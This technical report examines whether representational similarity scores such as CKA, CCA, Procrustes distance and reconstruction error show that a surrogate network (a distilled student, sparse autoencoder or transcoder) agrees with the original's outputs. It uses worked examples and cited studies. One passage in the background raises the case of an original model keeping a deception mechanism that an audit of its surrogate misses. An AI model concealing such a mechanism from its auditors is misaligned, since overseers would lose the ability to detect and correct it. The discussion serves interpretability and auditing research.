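# Internal similarity scores and functional agreement between surrogate and original networks

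## Background: two ways to ask whether a surrogate matches its original

A surrogate is a simpler or more readable stand-in for a neural network, called the original, that is too large, slow or opaque to work with directly. It can be a whole second network or just a few layers that replace some of the original's layers.

Anyone who builds a surrogate has to show that it matches the original, and can do so in two ways. One is to give both networks the same input and compare their outputs. The other is to compare their activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers often support a surrogate by comparing activations and leave the reader to assume that the outputs also match, but that assumption needs to be checked.

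Some surrogates can be compared with their originals only by their outputs. *CX-ToM* (2021), a paper on explaining image classifiers, uses "surrogate" for any simpler, interpretable model that approximates the behaviour of a complex one. Its example is LIME, which fits a linear model to the complex model's behaviour near a single input. The Alan Turing Institute's *Global Surrogates*, a catalogue page, covers stand-ins for a model's entire behaviour. A linear model has no inner layers to compare with the original's, so only its outputs can be compared. The question of internal similarity arises when the surrogate is itself a network or part of one, and three kinds of such surrogate recur in this report.

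**A separately trained student.** In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". People do this to fit a strong model onto a small device, and sometimes to get a model they can interpret. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) mentions that researchers have tried to get interpretable students for medical diagnostics and for finding rules of sentiment in text. The student has its own weights throughout and is often a different size from the teacher.

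A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active "features", which researchers hope to match with recognisable concepts. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. An SAE used as a surrogate replaces only the activations at one layer in the middle of the network, so nearly all of the original stays in place.

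Transformer language models alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all of a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse model that imitates what the MLPs compute, and left the attention layers unchanged. They then studied the result as a proxy for the original, tracing which features feed into which. The transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations that the replacements for earlier MLPs have already altered.

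In each case, the reader of the surrogate assumes that it is faithful to the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) make this point about simplified models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the case where the assumption matters most. Suppose an auditor searches a surrogate for a mechanism of deception and finds none. The auditor may conclude that the surrogate has no such mechanism, but the original could still have one.

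### Representations, and where to cut the network

A network with L layers is a chain of functions, each taking the previous one's result. Cut the chain after some layer. The front part turns an input x into a vector of activations h(x), and the back part g turns that vector into outputs, so that the original computes

f(x) = g(h(x)).

If we run N inputs through the front part and stack the activation vectors, one row per input, we get a matrix H with N rows and D columns, where D is the number of neurons in the layer. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs. Each column holds one neuron's activations across all inputs. For a language model, a row usually belongs to one token (a word or a fragment of one) in its context.

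The network can be cut cleanly at h only if everything after the cut depends only on h. In a transformer, the residual stream (the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output) meets this condition, provided h includes the vectors at all positions. The output of a single MLP does not, because other information bypasses the MLP and is combined with its output later. One can still replace an MLP's output and run the rest of the network, but g then takes that other information as a second input.

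Splicing means replacing h(x) with a surrogate's activations ĥ(x) and running the original's back part on them, so that the output is g(ĥ(x)). Gao and colleagues test an SAE by replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction during the forward pass and checking how the predictions change. A replacement model does this at many layers in one run. A student doesn't need splicing because it has its own back part and produces its own outputs.

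### Measuring agreement on the outputs

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, sort ways of comparing networks into two families. Representational measures compare activations at intermediate layers, while functional measures compare outputs. They treat each family as a partial view of similarity.

Outputs are easier to compare than internal representations because their columns have fixed meanings. If column 3 is the probability of "fish" in one network, it is also the probability of "fish" in the other, so the numbers can be compared directly. Most functional measures also need only black-box access, meaning they use the networks' inputs and outputs but not their internals.

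Three functional measures matter here, and we can compute all of them in a toy example with a vocabulary of three tokens. In this example, the original and a surrogate each assign probabilities to the token that follows each of two texts, A and B.

| Next token | Original, text A | Surrogate, text A | Original, text B | Surrogate, text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
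| dog | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| fish | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

*Top-1 agreement* is the share of inputs on which both networks rank the same output first. Suppose both networks rank "cat" first on text A, but on text B the original ranks "cat" first and the surrogate ranks "dog" first. Top-1 agreement across the two texts is 50%. Some authors instead report the share of inputs on which the top outputs differ, which they call disagreement or churn.

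*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) takes in all the probabilities. With p for the original's probabilities and q for the surrogate's,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i),

where the sum runs over the tokens and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. For text A this is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.40) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.10), or 0.236 − 0.139 + 0, which comes to about 0.097 nats. For text B it is about 0.001. A value of zero means identical probabilities.

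The two measures rank the texts in opposite order. On text A, the surrogate shifted a fifth of the probability from "cat" to "dog" but kept the same top token. On text B, it barely changed the probabilities, but the top token changed because the top two were nearly tied. Top-1 agreement matters to a user who uses only the most likely token, while the divergence matters to one who samples from the probabilities, so reporting both is useful. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports both for its replacement models. Readers comparing its figures with those in other papers should know that it computes the divergence over only the 100 highest-scoring tokens, at a single position in each prompt.

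*Increase in cross-entropy loss* compares how well the surrogate and the original predict the token that actually came next. A language model's loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave it. If text A continues with "cat", the original's loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.357 and the surrogate's is −ln 0.50 = 0.693, an increase of 0.336 nats. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, calls this increase a key evaluation metric for SAEs. Gao and colleagues report it as "delta cross-entropy". They subtract the original's loss because even a perfect reconstruction would have a loss above zero.

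But if text A had continued with "dog", the surrogate's loss would have been 0.693 nats lower than the original's, even though the surrogate's predictions differ from the original's by just as much as before. Such increases and decreases in loss can cancel when averaged over many tokens. The average increase would equal the KL divergence only if the continuations followed the original's probabilities (0.70 × 0.336 − 0.20 × 0.693 is again about 0.097). Real text does not follow them exactly, so a loss increase near zero is weaker evidence of agreement than a KL divergence near zero.

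Authors often rescale the loss increase into a percentage. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, defines "loss recovered" as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀),

where H_orig is the original's loss, H* the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and H₀ the loss when the activations are all set to zero. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.35 and 10.0 nats. The score is then 6.65/7.0, or 95%. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good next to it. The raw increase, 0.35 nats in this invented case, at least does not depend on how badly the network fares with a layer wiped out.

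### Equal accuracy is not agreement

The most common shortcut is to compare the two networks' accuracy, but equally accurate networks can still give different answers. If the original and the surrogate are each right on 90% of test items but wrong on different ones, they disagree on 20% of the test. According to Klabunde and colleagues, networks with error rates e₁ and e₂ can disagree on anywhere from |e₁ − e₂| to e₁ + e₂ of the items (or 100%, if the sum is larger). Two networks that are each right 60% of the time can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0 to 80% of the items.

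Accuracy also sets a lower limit on agreement, so two very accurate networks must agree on most items even if they are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three independently trained classifiers whose accuracies are 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of items, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%. Because the models were trained independently, the second pair's higher agreement is not evidence of copying. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distil another student from an unrelated teacher by the same procedure and measure how well that student agrees with the teacher of interest. Only agreement above this level counts as transfer from the teacher of interest to its own student. Klabunde and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to rescale disagreement by its possible range. Two 90%-accurate networks can disagree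 on between 0% and 20% of items, so disagreement on 10% is halfway along that range.

Distillation researchers distinguish generalization, which is how well the student performs on unseen data, from fidelity, which is how well it matches the teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a study of language models, reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between the two.

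Functional agreement, as used here, concerns the two networks' predictions. It differs from functional similarity as Almudévar and Ortega (2026) define it in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They call two representations functionally similar with respect to a task when each contains all the information about the task's answer that the other contains. This definition concerns what an ideal back part could extract from the activations. The networks' actual back parts may extract different amounts, and Almudévar and Ortega say explicitly that their definition does not require identical predictions.

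### Shared and unshared coordinates

Comparing the insides is harder, and how hard depends on the kind of surrogate.

An SAE's reconstruction ĥ(x) must have the same D coordinates as the original activations h(x), because g takes it as input. We can therefore measure the error as the length of ĥ(x) − h(x). The usual summary is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the variance of the original activations. The same measure works for a transcoder, because its output replaces an MLP's output coordinate by coordinate.

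A separately trained student has no such correspondence with the original. Its neuron 7 has no particular relation to the original's neuron 7, and the student may have fewer neurons. The order of neurons is arbitrary even within one network, because shuffling a layer's neurons and reordering the next layer's incoming weights to match doesn't change the function the network computes. Subtracting one version from the other, neuron by neuron, would give a large difference even though both compute the same function.

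A score for unaligned networks has to allow for some family of remappings before it counts anything as a difference. Suppose the original uses two neurons to represent two inputs as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the student represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The two vectors for each input differ by a length of about 1.41, which is more than the length of the vectors themselves, but they match perfectly if the student's plane is rotated by a quarter turn. Klabunde and colleagues list six families of remappings in common use, from reordering neurons to applying any invertible linear map with a shift. Some scores search for the best remapping and measure the remaining mismatch, as Procrustes distance does with rotations and reflections. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for the directions in the two representations that correlate most. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching neurons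 by comparing how similar the inputs are to one another within each network.

A score that permits rotation rates this pair as a perfect match. But if the student's unrotated vectors were spliced into the original, g would receive (0, 1) instead of (1, 0) and would treat the first input as if it were the second. Such scores are also unsuitable for comparing outputs. Klabunde and colleagues point out that any measure that permits reordering would rate two classifiers as equivalent even if each put 100% of its probability on a different class.

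### Why an internal score might be enough

Functional measures are simple to state, but researchers also use internal ones, partly because they take less computation. Squared error at one layer can be computed without running the back part of the network, and most SAEs already train on it. Karvonen notes that training on KL divergence as well, which requires running the rest of the network at every step, adds enough computation to have limited its adoption.

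Internal scores also need no labels. This is an advantage over accuracy and loss, but not over top-1 agreement and KL divergence, which do not need labels either.

The more important reason to use internal similarity scores is that they compare the networks' internal computations. Two networks can compute the same answers on a test set in different ways, as Barez and colleagues stress, and then disagree on inputs outside it. Someone who wants to explain the original by studying the surrogate needs their computations to match as well as their answers. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, distinguish "reconstruction", how well a transcoder approximates an MLP's output, from "replacement", how well the whole patched model approximates the original's predictions. They want good replacement because the patched model should be able to explain behaviour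 on its own, and because disturbing it should have the same effect as disturbing the original.

It is reasonable to hope that internal similarity and functional agreement go together, but they need not. A spliced surrogate that reproduced h exactly would give identical outputs, because the same g would process the same values. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) raises a similar possibility for students, that close alignment of internal features may cause close agreement with the teacher. But no surrogate of interest reproduces h exactly, and how much a small error in h changes the outputs depends on g, which an internal score leaves out. A student also has its own back part, so even a perfect internal match at one layer would not guarantee the same outputs.

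Two questions remain. The first is whether a good similarity score at a layer is enough to conclude that the surrogate's outputs agree with the original's. The second is whether a surrogate whose outputs agree is also internally similar, so that it can be used to explain how the original computes those outputs.

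## CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance: what they compute and what they ignore

Whether a good internal score is enough depends on what goes into the score. Every score in this section compares two representations of the same N inputs, H from the original and S from the surrogate. Researchers usually centre both matrices first by subtracting each neuron's mean from its column. None of the formulas includes the networks' outputs or the back part g.

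### Linear CKA and RSA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. The linear version, which most people use, takes three steps.

1. For every pair of inputs, take the dot product of their rows in H. This gives an N × N table, HHᵀ, of how similar the original's activations are for each pair.
2. Make the same table, SSᵀ, for the surrogate.
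3. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

The same number comes out of a formula that works with neurons instead of inputs, which is cheaper when there are many inputs:

CKA(H, S) = ‖SᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖SᵀS‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when the two tables are proportional. Rotating or reflecting one network's activations leaves all dot products as they were, and multiplying the activations by a constant only rescales the table, so neither changes the score. Stretching a single direction does change it.

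Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite linear CKA in terms of principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which activations vary, ordered by variance. Each pair of components, one from each network, contributes its squared correlation multiplied by both variances. If one direction has ten times the variance of another in both networks, it therefore counts a hundred times as much.

One can replace the dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel. The usual alternative is the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, whose bandwidth sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. With a wide bandwidth, it gives nearly the same CKA score as the dot product. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) cites a theorem that RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth grows.

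Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is an older method from neuroscience built on the same idea. It tabulates how *dissimilar* each pair of inputs is within each network, then correlates the two tables. The user's choice of dissimilarity measure determines which transformations leave the score unchanged. With squared Euclidean distances, RSA is very close to linear CKA. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Centered Kernel Distance* that, after centring, the difference between two such tables is proportional to the difference between CKA's two tables.

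### Mean CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

CCA finds a weighted sum of the original's neurons and a weighted sum of the surrogate's neurons whose correlation over the inputs, ρ₁, is as high as possible. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the previous sums, to get ρ₂, and continues until it has one pair for each dimension of the narrower layer. Mean CCA is the average of these correlations, which Kornblith and colleagues compute by dividing their sum by the number of neurons in the narrower layer. Some authors average the squared correlations instead.

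Correlation does not depend on scale, so CCA gives a direction with tiny variance as much weight as one with huge variance. Any invertible linear map of the activations leaves mean CCA unchanged, even one that shrinks a neuron's activity to a thousandth of its original size. Kornblith and colleagues credit Maithra Raghu and co-authors with an argument for this invariance. If a layer's activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix, multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse restores the same outputs, so the change seems to make no difference to how the network works.

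Kornblith and colleagues object that scale matters in training. Gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large components. They also prove that a score with this invariance becomes useless once a layer has as many neurons as inputs. With N inputs and N linearly independent columns, a weighted sum of the neurons can produce any list of N numbers, so every such layer correlates perfectly with every other.

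Two variants of CCA give low-variance directions less influence. SVCCA runs a principal component analysis on each matrix, keeps enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance (usually 99%), and computes mean CCA on those components, all of which count equally. PWCCA takes a weighted average of all the correlations. The weight of ρᵢ is the sum, over one network's neurons, of the absolute dot product between each neuron's activations and that network's i-th weighted sum. Because the weights come from only one network, swapping the two can change the score. Rotating that network's activations can also change it, because the absolute values depend on the individual neurons.

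CKA became the standard choice partly because of a test that Kornblith and colleagues ran on ten image classifiers with the same architecture and different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was in the same position. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 11.1% with PWCCA, 9.9% with SVCCA and 1.4% with mean CCA. On transformers, all the scores passed the test. This is good evidence that CKA can tell layers apart, but the test doesn't compare the networks' outputs.

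### Procrustes distance

The squared Procrustes distance between H and S is

min ‖H − SQ‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖S‖² − 2‖HᵀS‖∗,

where Q ranges over rotations and reflections and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If one layer is narrower, columns of zeros make up the difference. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first divide each centred matrix by its own length, so that the squared distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2. This section follows their convention.

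High-variance directions also dominate Procrustes distance, though less strongly than they dominate CKA. When two networks share a direction, its contribution to the last term of the formula grows with its variance, while its contribution to CKA's numerator grows with the square of that variance.

| Score | What can be done to a network's activations without changing the score | Influence of a shared direction |
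|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, shift | grows with variance squared |
| RSA | depends on the chosen dissimilarity | similar to CKA for squared Euclidean distance |
| Mean CCA | any invertible linear map, shift | the same for every direction |
| SVCCA | rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, shift | all or nothing, depending on the variance cut |
| PWCCA | uniform rescaling, shift | grows roughly with standard deviation |
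| Procrustes, centred and scaled | rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, shift | grows with variance |

### An example with two activations

Suppose the original network has a layer with two neurons, whose activations a and b are independent and have mean zero. The variance is 100 for a and 1 for b. The layers after it use only b and output its sign, which is positive for half the inputs and negative for the other half.

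Surrogate A reproduces a exactly and sets b to zero, and Surrogate B does the reverse. If we splice Surrogate A into the original, the back part always receives b = 0, so it gives the same answer for every input and matches the original on half of them. If we splice in Surrogate B instead, the output matches the original on every input.

CKA uses HᵀH, SᵀS and SᵀH, each averaged over inputs. HᵀH has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so its length is √(100² + 1²), or 100.005. For Surrogate A, SᵀS and SᵀH each have a single nonzero entry, 100, so its CKA is 100² / (100.005 × 100), or 0.99995. For Surrogate B, the corresponding entries are both 1, so its CKA is 1 / 100.005, or 0.01. Reconstruction error gives the same ranking, since Surrogate A misses 1 of the total variance of 101 and Surrogate B misses 100.

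Mean CCA gives both surrogates the same score. Each has one neuron that matches the original perfectly and one dead neuron, which is always zero and correlates with nothing, so the correlations are 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, or 1 if we discard the dead neuron first.

SVCCA with the usual 99% threshold ranks the two surrogates in the wrong order, because a accounts for 100/101 (99.01%) of the variance in the original and the cut removes b before the comparison begins. If PWCCA takes its weights from the original and counts both neurons, it weights a and b in proportion to their standard deviations, 10 and 1, so Surrogate A scores 10/11 and Surrogate B scores 1/11. If it takes its weights from the surrogates, both score 1. The squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2 × 100/√(101 × 100) for Surrogate A and 2 − 2/√101 for Surrogate B.

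| Measure | Surrogate A (keeps a) | Surrogate B (keeps b) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 50% | 100% |
| Linear CKA | 0.99995 | 0.01 |
| FVU (0 is perfect) | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Mean CCA, over both neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA, weights from the original | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 is perfect, 2 is the maximum) | 0.01 | 1.80 |

Surrogate B is not ahead of Surrogate A on any internal score in the table. If the back part used the sign of a instead, Surrogate A would agree with the original every time and Surrogate B half the time, but the matrices H and S would not change, so neither would any internal score. Changing the weighting cannot fix this, because the right weighting depends on g.

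Ding and colleagues took the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google, and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. At each step they trained a linear classifier on what was left to tell positive from negative film reviews. As the threshold for a meaningful difference, they used the distance between BERT models that differ only in their random starting weights. The CKA distance between the damaged and intact layers did not reach this threshold until 97% of the components were gone, when the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance reached it with about 85% of the components deleted and accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%.

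The small components of BERT's last layer therefore carry information that matters for at least one task, yet CKA barely changes when they are removed. But Ding and colleagues trained a new classifier for this test, so these figures measure what can be extracted from the layer, not BERT's own outputs.

### Changing CKA while behaviour stays nearly the same

The best-known critique of CKA is from 2022. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, began with a theorem about moving some of the points in a representation. Take a copy of a centred representation and shift some of its points by a distance c, all in the same direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

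ρ/(1 − ρ) × (‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / mean squared length of all points) × √PR.

In this formula, ρ is the share of points that stay where they are, which we can take to be at most one half. PR is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the principal components. It estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. In the example above it is 1.02, because nearly all the variance lies along the direction a.

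The limit is usually small. Once the shift is much larger than everything else, the copy's table of dot products shows little beyond which points moved. But the shift doesn't affect the outputs if the next layer's weights are orthogonal to its direction, because that layer then computes exactly what it did before. The theorem also covers the case where only one point moves. Then ρ/(1 − ρ) is about 1/N, so with tens of thousands of inputs, one distant outlier can bring CKA close to zero.

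Davari and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations of 10,000 images at the last layer before the output. Then they moved the activations of one class in a direction that did not cross any of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and moved sets fell to almost zero, while a single linear classifier still classified both with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single point far enough also lowered CKA sharply.

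This kind of change affects other scores differently. Islam and colleagues drew two clusters of points and widened the gap between them. CKA fell, while SVCCA stayed at its maximum. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) applies perturbations that keep the classes linearly separable and also finds that CKA falls, while a score based on matching functions defined on the two representations stays stable.

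These are false alarms, where the score is low but the behaviour is intact. A high score with different behaviour is more dangerous for someone who relies on a surrogate. Davari and colleagues also report a result relevant to this risk. They compared the early layers of a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, a network trained on random labels and an untrained network. CKA between these layers was fairly high, even though the networks' filters looked nothing alike and their features were not equally useful for classifying images.

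They also showed that one can set CKA almost at will. Researchers often compute CKA between every pair of layers in a network and display the results as a heat map. Davari and colleagues retrained a classifier to match a heat map of their choosing while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they pushed linear CKA between all layers as high as possible, and 85.4% after they pushed it as low as possible. They then made heat maps that looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, losing at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. In the network with high CKA everywhere, retraining had moved a group of points from a single class far away from the rest. The theorem describes this kind of shift, but the objective had not specified it.

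This result is weaker evidence about functional agreement than the accuracies suggest. Networks that are right 85.9% and 85.4% of the time could disagree on anything from 0.5% to 28.7% of images. Training the network to preserve the old outputs makes the upper end unlikely, but accuracy alone cannot rule it out. The heat maps also compare layers within one network, not an original with its surrogate. Davari and colleagues say that they do not aim to discredit linear CKA, and that many applications may never meet the transformations they study. They advise caution above all when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained. I would extend that caution to any surrogate whose training rewards a high CKA with the original, since an optimiser can evidently raise the score in ways that have little to do with outputs.

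### Too few inputs and too many neurons

So far we have treated the scores as exact, as if we had unlimited inputs. With a limited sample, even two unrelated representations score above zero. Xiong and colleagues trace part of this bias to the entries in each network's similarity table that compare an input with itself. These entries are large and positive in both tables, so the tables partly match even if every other entry is noise.

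Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this baseline grows with the ratio of neurons to inputs. For two layers of D neurons filled with independent Gaussian noise, linear CKA is about D/(N + D), where N is the number of inputs. Two unrelated layers of 1,000 neurons would score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.01 on 100,000. A wide student can therefore look closer to its teacher than a narrow one just because it is wider. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that, in language models, ordinary CKA rose when the researchers added noise to a representation or shuffled which input went with which, while a debiased version did not.

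Debiasing helps, but Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA or of squared Procrustes distance can be entirely free of bias. For small samples, they recommend considering the centered kernel distance, which is the distance between the two centered similarity tables, whereas CKA is the cosine between them. This distance has an unbiased estimator, whose variance shrinks as inputs and neurons are added, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. However, the distance has no fixed upper limit and changes if one network's activations are rescaled.

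Gröger and colleagues offer a correction that works for any score. They shuffle the rows of one matrix, which pairs each input with the wrong activations, and recompute the score. After 200 shuffles they take the value τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which inflates the score further, because the best of many chance results is higher than a typical one. The correction then has to repeat that search within each shuffle.

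The correction can overturn a conclusion. Under the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even when some process images and others text. Gröger and colleagues re-examined 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, using layers with up to eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. After correction, the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. It stayed at about 0.85 for a score based only on whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

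Scoring higher than shuffled data is a weak test for a surrogate. Surrogate A would pass it easily and still agree with the original only half the time. More data would not reveal the problem, because 0.99995 is already Surrogate A's exact CKA.

### What the scores say about decoders

A better case for these scores is based on what a later layer could read out of the activations. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) consider linear decoders, which estimate a target number for each input from a weighted sum of the activations. They fit one decoder to H and another to S for the same targets, measure how well the two lists of decoded values agree, and average the result over many random sets of targets.

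For a target list z, the decoder for H has the weights w that maximise

(1/N) zᵀHw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term rewards decoded values that line up with the targets, and the second is a penalty that keeps the decoder in check. The choice of G decides which similarity score comes out:

- If G penalises only the size of the weights, the average alignment, rescaled to a maximum of 1, is exactly linear CKA.
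- If G is the covariance of the activations, which penalises the size of the decoded signal, the result is the mean squared CCA correlation (for layers of equal width).
- A sum of the two penalties gives ridge regression and leads to another published measure, the GULP distance.

This also explains why the scores weight directions as they do. Decoding a signal from a high-variance direction takes only small weights, so a penalty on the weights favours such directions. Penalising the decoded signal instead removes that advantage.

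On this account, a high CKA value means that linear decoders fitted to the surrogate and to the original give similar predictions, averaged over possible targets. The next layer of a network usually begins with a linear map, so the information a linear decoder can recover is a reasonable but imperfect guide to what that layer can use.

Harvey and colleagues prove a related result for Procrustes distance. Let P be the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations, and let E be the average squared distance between the decoded values. If the normalisation gives both similarity tables a trace of 1, then

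P⁴/R ≤ E ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R,

where R is the participation ratio of the difference between the two tables, and is at least 2. The right-hand side shows that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between decoders. The reverse holds only when R is small. If R is 100 and E is just 0.01, for example, P² can be as large as 1, halfway to its maximum of 2. Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter of the two.

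These results are weak for our purposes because they average over decoding targets. Harvey and colleagues assume that the targets are uncorrelated from one input to the next and have equal variance, as if every input had received its own random number. The original network uses one back part rather than a random sample of decoders, and the readout that matters may be among those on which the surrogate does worst. In the two-activation example, that readout is b. A decoder for b fitted to Surrogate A returns zero for every input, because a contains no information about b, while one fitted to Surrogate B returns the same values as one fitted to the original. The average over all targets is still 0.99995 for Surrogate A and 0.01 for Surrogate B, because decoders with a penalty on their weights mostly pick up a.

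The framework also fits a new decoder to each representation, and that decoder can undo a rotation, whereas a spliced surrogate has to work with the original network's later layers, which can't undo one.

The BERT experiment shows that small components can carry information needed for a task in a real network, as well as in a contrived example like this one. One could still object that a trained network would not devote its largest activation to something that doesn't affect its outputs. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give this objection some theoretical support. They study networks that solve a hard task with no more units than it requires. If a linear map with a shift turns one such network's activations into the other's at two adjacent layers, then the individual neurons used for the task must also match, up to rescaling. They conclude that the choice of similarity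 measure matters little for hard enough tasks. But a high CKA does not guarantee that such a map exists. Surrogate A has a CKA of 0.99995, yet it fails the theorem's condition because no linear map can recover b from its activations.

Harvey and colleagues mention that one could replace the average with a fixed target chosen for the question being studied. For a surrogate, the natural target is the original network's output. But anyone who has those outputs can compare the surrogate's outputs with them directly.

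## Reconstruction error at a single layer

An SAE's reconstruction has the same coordinates as the original activations and passes through the original network's later layers, so comparing the two requires no rotation and no new decoder. If an internal score predicts functional agreement anywhere, it should do so here, and the mathematics is simple enough to show when it will.

### Training, FVU and splicing

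An SAE turns an activation vector h into a vector of features z, and then turns z into a reconstruction ĥ:

z = ReLU(W₁(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W₂z + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector z has one entry per feature, many more than h has, and most of them are zero for any given input. Each column of W₂ is a direction in activation space, so ĥ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the few directions whose features are active.

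Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty that keeps z sparse, often a multiple of the sum of its entries. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active features per token. The penalty also shrinks the active features towards zero, which distorts the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a "TopK" SAE, which keeps only the k largest entries of z and can therefore train on squared error without a sparsity penalty. Neither training objective includes the network's outputs.

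The fraction of variance unexplained puts the squared error on a common scale:

FVU = mean of ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 200 from h̄ and reconstructions miss by 20, the FVU is 0.1, and authors may write that the SAE "explains 90% of the variance". A surrogate that always returned h̄ would score 1, and a worse one can score above 1.

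To measure the effect on outputs, researchers substitute the reconstructions for the original activations at every position of a text, then measure the increase in loss or the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original network's. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and used the loss increase as its main measure of fidelity. It reported FVU as a secondary measure, noting that FVU does not account for the error's effect on the loss.

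### A guarantee for the worst case

A small reconstruction error does guarantee a small change in the outputs, provided the back part g cannot amplify differences without limit. Suppose there is a constant L such that

‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖

for any two activation vectors u and v. Such a function is called Lipschitz. Taking u = ĥ and v = h shows that the outputs of the spliced network differ from the original's by at most L times the reconstruction error. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, state this for averages over inputs: the root-mean-square output error is at most L times the root-mean-square reconstruction error.

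If g returns logits (the scores that a network converts into probabilities), the bound also implies that the top-ranked output stays the same whenever its logit exceeds the next highest by more than √2 × L × ‖ĥ − h‖. This is because the gap between two logits can change by at most √2 times the length of the logit error.

L can be very large because it has to cover the most sensitive direction at the most sensitive point, even if no reconstruction error ever occurs there. The usual way to bound L for a deep network is to multiply the constants of the individual layers, which assumes that each layer most amplifies exactly the direction that the previous layer amplified most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they return their input unchanged, so their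 true constant is 1. Ten such pairs would give a bound of 10²⁰, although the true constant would still be 1.

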